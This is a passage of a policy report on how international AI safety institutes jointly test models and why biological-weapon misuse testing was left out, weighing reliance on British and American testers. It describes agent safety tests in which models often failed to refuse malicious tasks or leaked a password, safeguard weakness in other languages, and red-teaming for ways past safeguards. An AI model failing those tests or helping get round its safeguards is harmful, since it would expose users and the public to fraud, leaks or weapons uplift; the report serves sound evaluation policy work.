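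The Network chose to test AI agents and published the results in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan as a leader.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they chose fraud and leaks after looking at research on agents and common risks in real use. Criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, for instance, and digital assistants handle their users' personal data. Those are good reasons, but a preference for common risks will nearly always exclude rare, catastrophic ones such as biological attacks.

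*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. Seah and colleagues list 158 tasks, which members used in nine languages, so the variety was smaller than the total suggests. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. One of these, HarmBench, has a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but the Network took only four tasks from HarmBench, all on fraud.

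Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others looked innocent, such as posting messages from a file when one of them contained a password. The agent passed that task if it left the password out or asked the user what to do.

The agents did badly, with a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with a best of about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. The tasks and models had changed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that safeguards weaken when a model can act. The two automatic judges disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases.

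For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and a second public benchmark, Intercode. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as a contribution of deep technical expertise. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The testers found that software faults had affected 13 to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Similar faults in a biological test of an agent could make a dangerous model look harmless.

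The Network's own accounts show how the five countries divided the work:

| Country | Multilingual exercise (February 2025) | Agent exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Co-led it; repeated the Japanese tests; translated hacking tasks | Translated tasks; reviewed results; checked Singapore's English reviews |
| South Korea | Translated hacking tasks; reviewed replies | Tried other settings; reviewed results; studied hacking transcripts |
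| Canada | Translated and reviewed the Cantonese prompts and replies | Translated tasks; reviewed results; studied hacking transcripts |
| Singapore | Co-led it; ran the tests in all ten languages | Led the tests on fraud and leaks |
| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; reviewed replies | Supplied tasks; tried other settings; reviewed results |

None of these jobs required a biologist, so taking part is not evidence that an institute has one.

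### From American to British leadership

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was its first chair. At first, the Network seemed able to take on biological testing. In a November 2024 joint statement on risk assessment, it raised the possibility of joint risk assessments, and one of its three working groups dealt with the risks of advanced systems.

American involvement then declined. The US institute had led the pilot, but for the hacking tests of February 2025 it only offered advice and helped with the analysis, and it is not among the participants in the agent exercise. Korea AISI notes the change of government in Washington in its slides, which also show that the chair was undecided from the Paris summit in February until July.

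The US CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025. They confirmed its current name, which no longer contains the word "safety", and Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British AI minister said the Network's mission was to build trust in AI.

The US centre describes its own aims differently in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), where it promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and says its participation should help counter authoritarian influence.

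All three joint exercises took place before the change of name and leadership, so that change can't explain why they left out biology. British leadership might help bring biology into the tests, since Britain has the best-documented biological team of any member, but so far Britain has used its role to promote better testing methods in general.

### Guidance in place of new tests

The Network has announced no joint exercise since July 2025 and has turned to written advice. On 13 February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated evaluations, in which software or another model marks the answers. The list is based on the discussions in San Diego. NIST's announcement of the list does not mention CBRN or any other particular hazard.

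A longer guide followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises independent testers on how to run automated evaluations that others have written. It excludes refusal tests, red teaming, tests of agents, assessments that need a specialist's judgement, and uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to write new questions or interpret the results.

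These exclusions cover most of what an institute would need to study biological misuse. The guide would help an institute run an existing set of biology questions with automatic marking, but not judge whether a novel answer would work or whether a beginner could use it. The guide uses hacking as its example of a misuse risk to test. The members may cover the excluded methods in later publications.

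Parts of the advice would still improve a biology test. Testers measuring the most a model can do should adjust their prompts to reduce refusals and record whether the model's safeguards were on. As a rule of thumb, they should use 70 to 80% of the questions to find the best settings and report the score on the rest. An institute with 200 expert-written biology questions would then have only 40 to 60 left for the final score, too few for a precise result.

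Three members published essays alongside the guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). SG AISI wrote about testing whole systems instead of models alone. INESIA advised testers with little time or money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if these reveal something. Canada's CAISI addressed CBRN directly in an essay on what testers should keep secret. The Network plans to give particular attention to agents next.

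### Why biology is hard to test jointly

Members put the prompts from the multilingual exercise in a public online repository, where anyone can use them to repeat the test. They could not publish a serious biology test this way. Canada's CAISI explains in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that an effective CBRN test may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons. The answer key would then be dangerous regardless of the model's responses.

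Canada's CAISI thinks testers might share such material in limited cases, with carefully vetted people who need it for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would get a description of how the testers built and checked the set, perhaps with some invented examples. CAISI considers the Network's members suitable to receive another kind of sensitive information, the methods that get past a model's safeguards.

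Vetting is a problem because the group's ten members have no common security clearance. Few officials from Kenya or Singapore, for instance, could get the clearance that Britain's Chem-Bio posts require, because it depends on long residence in the UK. National secrecy laws may also stop an institute from sharing material with foreigners it trusts.

The material would also spread beyond the institutes. For the multilingual exercise, Australia used researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts with Microsoft's translation tool in Excel and had a native speaker correct them. It chose this method to keep the data secure, which was reasonable for prompts about plagiarism, but a biological answer key would probably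 need a translation program on an isolated computer. The reviewer would have to speak the language, understand virology and hold a clearance. The Network could find only one person to review the Telugu replies, even without requiring virology knowledge or a clearance.

In the pilot, the three teams had to exchange code and read the transcripts together to find out why their arithmetic results differed. In a biology test, institutes could keep their questions private and share only the scores, but they might then mistake a software fault for a real difference between their findings.

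These obstacles apply mainly to capability evaluations. Refusal tests are easier to share, and MLCommons had already published some requests about weapons. If a model complied, the reviewers would have to keep its replies private. But both models in the multilingual exercise were free to download, so anyone could have produced similar replies. Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a joint test of biological knowledge, but a weaker one for the missing weapons category.

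### Two countries or ten

The American and British institutes tested school arithmetic with the Network, but covered biology in their own joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in the same month as the pilot. Each institute ran its own tests, so neither had to give the other its questions. The US-Korean exchanges on CBRN also took place outside the Network.

Trust is easier to arrange between two countries than among ten, because two need only one agreement on handling secrets, while ten could need as many as 45, one for each pair. Two institutes with biologists can also discuss a model's worrying answer in detail, but most of the Network's members have no publicly known biologist. The larger group can check answers in more languages. Britain and the United States would struggle to check a model's replies in Kiswahili or Telugu without help from other members.

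Testing by two countries can also break down. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had asked American developers not to give Britain new models before release, and had since reversed that decision.

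The Network's exercises avoided this danger because they mostly used models that anyone could download. Since those models were already public, the Network could not have used the exercises to warn a developer about them before release.

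## Arguments for and against relying on British and American testers

In August 2026, a month before American developers held new models back from Britain, Marta Granados Hernández argued in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that London was the best place to get an independent judgement of a dangerous model. She was writing about AI risks in general. Applied to biological misuse, the case for relying on British and American testers combines four claims:

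- specialists are scarce
- every new team that holds hazardous test material might leak it
- the leading developers give early access mainly to London and Washington
- a good test of a model in one country makes another test elsewhere unnecessary

The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) took the opposite view for Australia and called for a national institute with "sovereign evaluation capability". In the survey behind the article, 64 experts ranked easier access to dangerous capabilities as the most pressing of five threats. They estimated a 40–50% chance that it would cause more than nine deaths or $20 million in losses within five years. But the category combined hacking with CBRN weapons, so the ranking doesn't show how worried they were about biological misuse.

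### Scarce specialists

The British institute pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, according to The New York Times. Smaller institutes have fewer people to spare. Korea AISI had 14 staff in 2025, according to Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim in CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*, so three biologists would have filled about a fifth of its posts. Bae and Kim doubted that it could look deeply into security risks on top of its other tasks.

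The pay gap mostly reflects competition for AI engineers, though, and an institute could borrow biologists from its government's health or defence bodies.

British specialists are scarce too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns the British institute not to overstretch its technical staff. The institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Korea AISI alone had evaluated 42 by August 2026, though probably in less depth. The British institute could not give every foreign model a full biological test, but it might cope if each country sent only its strongest.

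A government that relies on British testers also needs someone who can understand their findings. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge in biology, GPT-6 Astra scored above or below the expert threshold depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. An official who received only one of those scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Supporters of relying on British and American testers can reply that governments often act on intelligence from allies that they cannot check. British testers could also explain their conclusion in plain language. That works as long as the partner is frank and both governments want to know the same thing.

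### The risk of leaks

Biological questions and answers could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep them in few places. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model, including accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended. The study covers private evaluators rather than governments, and it focuses mainly on protecting the model. Applying it to a government's biology questions is an extrapolation, but a stolen password could expose those questions as well as a model.

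Suppose, with invented numbers, that each team has an independent 1% chance of a leak each year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 2% with two teams and 6.8% with seven. Adding five teams would increase the risk by almost as much even if companies and contractors already hold such material. Going from 10 holders to 15, for example, would raise the chance from 9.6% to 14%.

A leak may help an attacker, but it also ruins the test. If all the institutes used the British institute's questions, a single leak would ruin the test for everyone, whereas if each wrote its own, the others could keep testing. Having more teams write questions therefore makes a leak more likely but can make testing as a whole more robust.

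The added risk also depends on what material a new team holds. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. A team that interprets British results might need to see the methods and a few sample questions on a visit to London, without taking an answer key home.

### Early access to models

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Britain has reached agreements with both companies, as well as with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute's lack of legal power may therefore make companies more willing to work with it.

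The best evidence for relying on British and American testers comes from this early access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, British testers found more than a dozen flaws that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, according to CEPA, and OpenAI fixed them all. That description probably overstates the danger, since an attacker needs much more than a chatbot's answers. But people everywhere got the corrected model, so Japan and South Korea benefited without employing a biologist or seeing any test questions.

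The argument's weakness is that Britain's own access depends on the United States. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The EU, which had just negotiated access to Mythos, lost it within days. The US government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

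Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, reportedly without giving British testers the access that similar American organisations had (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from Britain until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

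The US government reversed that decision 17 days after the request became public. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models, but that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* points out that the US government can withhold American models at will. A government that relies on British testers therefore also relies on the US government.

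These disputes were mainly about hacking, so applying them to biology is partly extrapolation. But a tester without access to a model can't test it for biological risk either. The British institute could not check Anthropic's own biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 before release.

The September cut-off is a reason not to rely on British testers, but a national team would not by itself solve the problem. A Japanese or French biology team would have been no better off, since it would have needed access to the same model from the same company.

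### Partners with other priorities

Britain and the United States both dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, which critics of relying on them can take as a sign that priorities change. The new names are weak evidence of that for biology. Bae and Kim include biological weapons among the national threats Britain meant to concentrate on, so the change may even have favoured biological testing.

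Who controls the American centre is a better reason to worry. In about April 2026, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help run it, Reuters reported. One was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office later made the request to keep models from Britain. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A foreign institute that depended on the American centre would have to wait while the US government protected its own systems.

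The United States would have more reason to share a biological warning, because an outbreak abroad could reach America. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, can imagine Western governments warning even China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. This reply is plausible, but it is an extrapolation. It applies better to urgent warnings than to routine results, which might reveal how a government tests models or which threats it fears.

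### Whether one test is enough

Granados Hernández worries that competing national standards would subject companies to overlapping tests. Repeated testing would also take up specialists' time. But she reports that Bradley doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

Safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English, which is one reason for other countries to repeat British and American tests. The Network's evidence for this concerned other harms, so it may not apply to biology. The British institute could also bring in Korean or Japanese speakers for its own test.

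Another argument against relying on British and American testers does rest on evidence from biology. Refusal scores go out of date, as they did when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. But the British institute could have repeated the refusal test itself.

A separate team can also find what the others missed. Suppose each team finds 70% of the ways past a model's safeguards and their misses are independent. Two teams together would find 91%, and a third would raise the total to 97.3%. But teams that learned from one another probably miss many of the same flaws. A third team would add most if it worked in another language or had different specialists, and much less if it reused the British testers' questions.

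### A domestic model that anyone can download

If a company in Seoul is about to release an open-weight model that no foreign tester has examined, the argument that one test is enough doesn't apply. But the model may be less capable than those British testers have already examined, in which case its release might add little danger.

The American government may not want to test open-weight models or models developed in these five countries. Money Today (2026) reported on an American proposal to give government testers up to 30 days with closed models before release, mainly to check their hacking ability. The discussions included leaving out open-weight models. The five companies in the American centre's programme are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and none is based in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore or France.

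London could download the model after release, but by then it would be too late to stop copies from spreading.

The company's own government is better placed to arrange an earlier test because it can attach conditions to grants, computing time or public contracts. Canada and France might also find it easier to ask for one because they and their leading developers, Cohere and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 (Nichols 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

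An institute could start its own testing with ordinary virology and laboratory questions instead of hazardous ones, and compare the new model's scores with those of older models that specialists have already studied. If the new model scored well below them, the institute could reasonably give it low priority for further testing. If it came close or did better, biologists from a health or defence agency would run a harder test, perhaps with British help. This would save specialists' time, but a general exam could miss a model trained for one narrow biological task.

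Relying on British and American testers works poorly in this case. Someone in the country has to notice the model in time and decide whether a specialist should examine it, though the institute doesn't need a full Chem-Bio team.

### A foreign model with only a summary of its results

The British institute might test a new American model and tell Canada or Japan only that it gives beginners "some" help with biological weapons and that its safeguards are "adequate". This could easily happen because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

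Relying on British and American testers works well if the developer can fix the problem for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The Canadian government wouldn't need to know how the flaw worked. But the testers' summary would be less useful if ministers had to decide whether to let government laboratories use the model or to pay for new defences against an outbreak.

Officials without biological training could still find out what kind of test was done. They could ask whether the testers turned off the safeguards, which version of the model they tested and in which languages, and whether they compared people using the model with people using the open web.

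If the model helped with one step of making an agent, a biologist would be needed to judge whether that step was hard to begin with. A biologist would also need to check whether the test covered the threat of most concern to this country or only Britain's main concern. Such details can change the conclusion, as the choice of core tasks did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

A full national testing team with only the public version of the model would not solve this problem either. The most useful addition would be a few people whom British officials trust enough to show more than the summary.

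### Bargaining for access

Governments and companies have begun to negotiate over access to restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 partners needed White House approval to use the most restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though the White House described participation as voluntary. A country that wants access may therefore have to persuade both the developer and the US government.

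South Korea's experience shows how uncertain access to American models can be. In May 2026 the country's talks with Anthropic about Mythos had stalled, and OpenAI was offering its own security programme instead, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*. By 3 June The Korea Times (2026) was reporting on Korean partners in Anthropic's restricted programme. Samsung and SK hynix had both invested in Anthropic, and Samsung had reportedly put in several trillion won, but it is unclear whether that helped. On 12 June the United States banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

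Access to such a programme would not have solved the testing problem, because its members use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. RUSI distinguishes this from the access that governments and independent evaluators need to assess a model's safety. To test for biological risk, an institute would want time with the model before release, a version without safeguards and permission to ask hazardous questions.

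The agreements that Asian governments have announced offer less than that:

| Government | Developer | Announced cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | OpenAI | Evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields; testing in Korean |
| South Korea | Anthropic | Misuse risks in Korean; red teaming of AI agents; effects on cyberattacks and defence |
| Singapore | Microsoft | Ways to test advanced models; exchange of good practice |

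Digital Today reported that South Korea had an agreement with Anthropic, and *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that Singapore had one with Microsoft. According to MLex, South Korea's science ministry said the United States, Britain and Japan already had safety agreements with OpenAI. Any of these agreements could lead to early access, but companies can much more easily promise to exchange methods than to share an unreleased model.

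Japan is also negotiating, mostly about hacking. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that a draft revision of the national AI plan promised closer work with foreign agencies and developers on misuse, with an emphasis on cyberattacks. In November 2026 the government was seeking early access to data on software vulnerabilities from American AI companies, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. It could ask for early warnings about biological risks in the same talks.

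Leicht's *Import Imperatives* advises countries without leading developers to make deals with several suppliers and keep some less advanced AI of their own. The advice is about the supply of AI, but the reasoning also applies to testing. An institute with agreements in London, Washington and Brussels, and with several companies, would lose less if one partner withdrew. This protection is limited because a single order from Washington can affect several American companies at once.

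Open-weight models are an imperfect fallback. In a paper announced by the University of Surrey, Rogoyski and Woodward warn that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, one foreign government could control both a country's main supply of models and its fallback. Open models are useful to testers for practice, but testing one can't replace testing the closed model that people use.

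Expertise can help an institute in these negotiations. OpenAI had a practical reason to give GPT-5 to British testers, because they found flaws that its own staff had missed. An institute that can only receive results has less to offer in return. South Korea or Singapore could offer biological tests in languages that British testers can't easily cover, if they had someone who could judge the answers.

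### Ways to divide the work

Several writers have proposed ways to share AI testing between countries. None of them gives particular biological tasks to particular institutes.

Bae and Kim want South Korea to participate actively in assessments led by the United States and Britain. They also want the government to consider a separate body for national security threats, because they see Korea AISI as mainly concerned with ethical and safety risks in the private sector. Under their plan, biological testing might well move out of Korea AISI. They recommend dividing roles with allies according to each country's strengths, but their examples are chips, cloud services and data centres.

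A small team with security clearance would fit that approach. It might consist of a virologist or bacteriologist, someone who knows how attackers work, and one or two engineers. They would question British and American testers about their results, check domestic models and tell ministers how sure they were. The team would cost far less than a laboratory programme. But its government would first need an agreement on handling secrets, and the British government might still refuse to share enough for the team to do its job.

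In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Chatham House also favours cooperation within regions and among middle powers, and argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence needed in a shared crisis. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see Britain as a possible "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created the British institute.

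Japan, South Korea and Singapore could share scarce staff through a regional pool. They might jointly pay for one secure room and a few biologists, with each country providing reviewers in its own languages. But the pool would lack biological expertise if no member brought any. A pool that included Britain would have that expertise, but the other members would partly depend on Britain for it. All the members would still need American companies to provide the leading closed models.

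Governments could also hire specialist non-profits. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an American evaluator, nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The company also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). No government institute in the five countries is publicly known to have such close access.

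METR specialises in what AI can do by itself, so its arrangement could be a model for biological testing but is not an example of it. A group such as SecureBio, which already writes biological tests, would be a better choice. An American non-profit might keep its access if the US government shut out foreign governments, but it might also be forbidden to share the results with a foreign client. The contract should therefore specify what the client will receive, how detailed it will be and who may read it. The client would still need its own biologist to write those terms.
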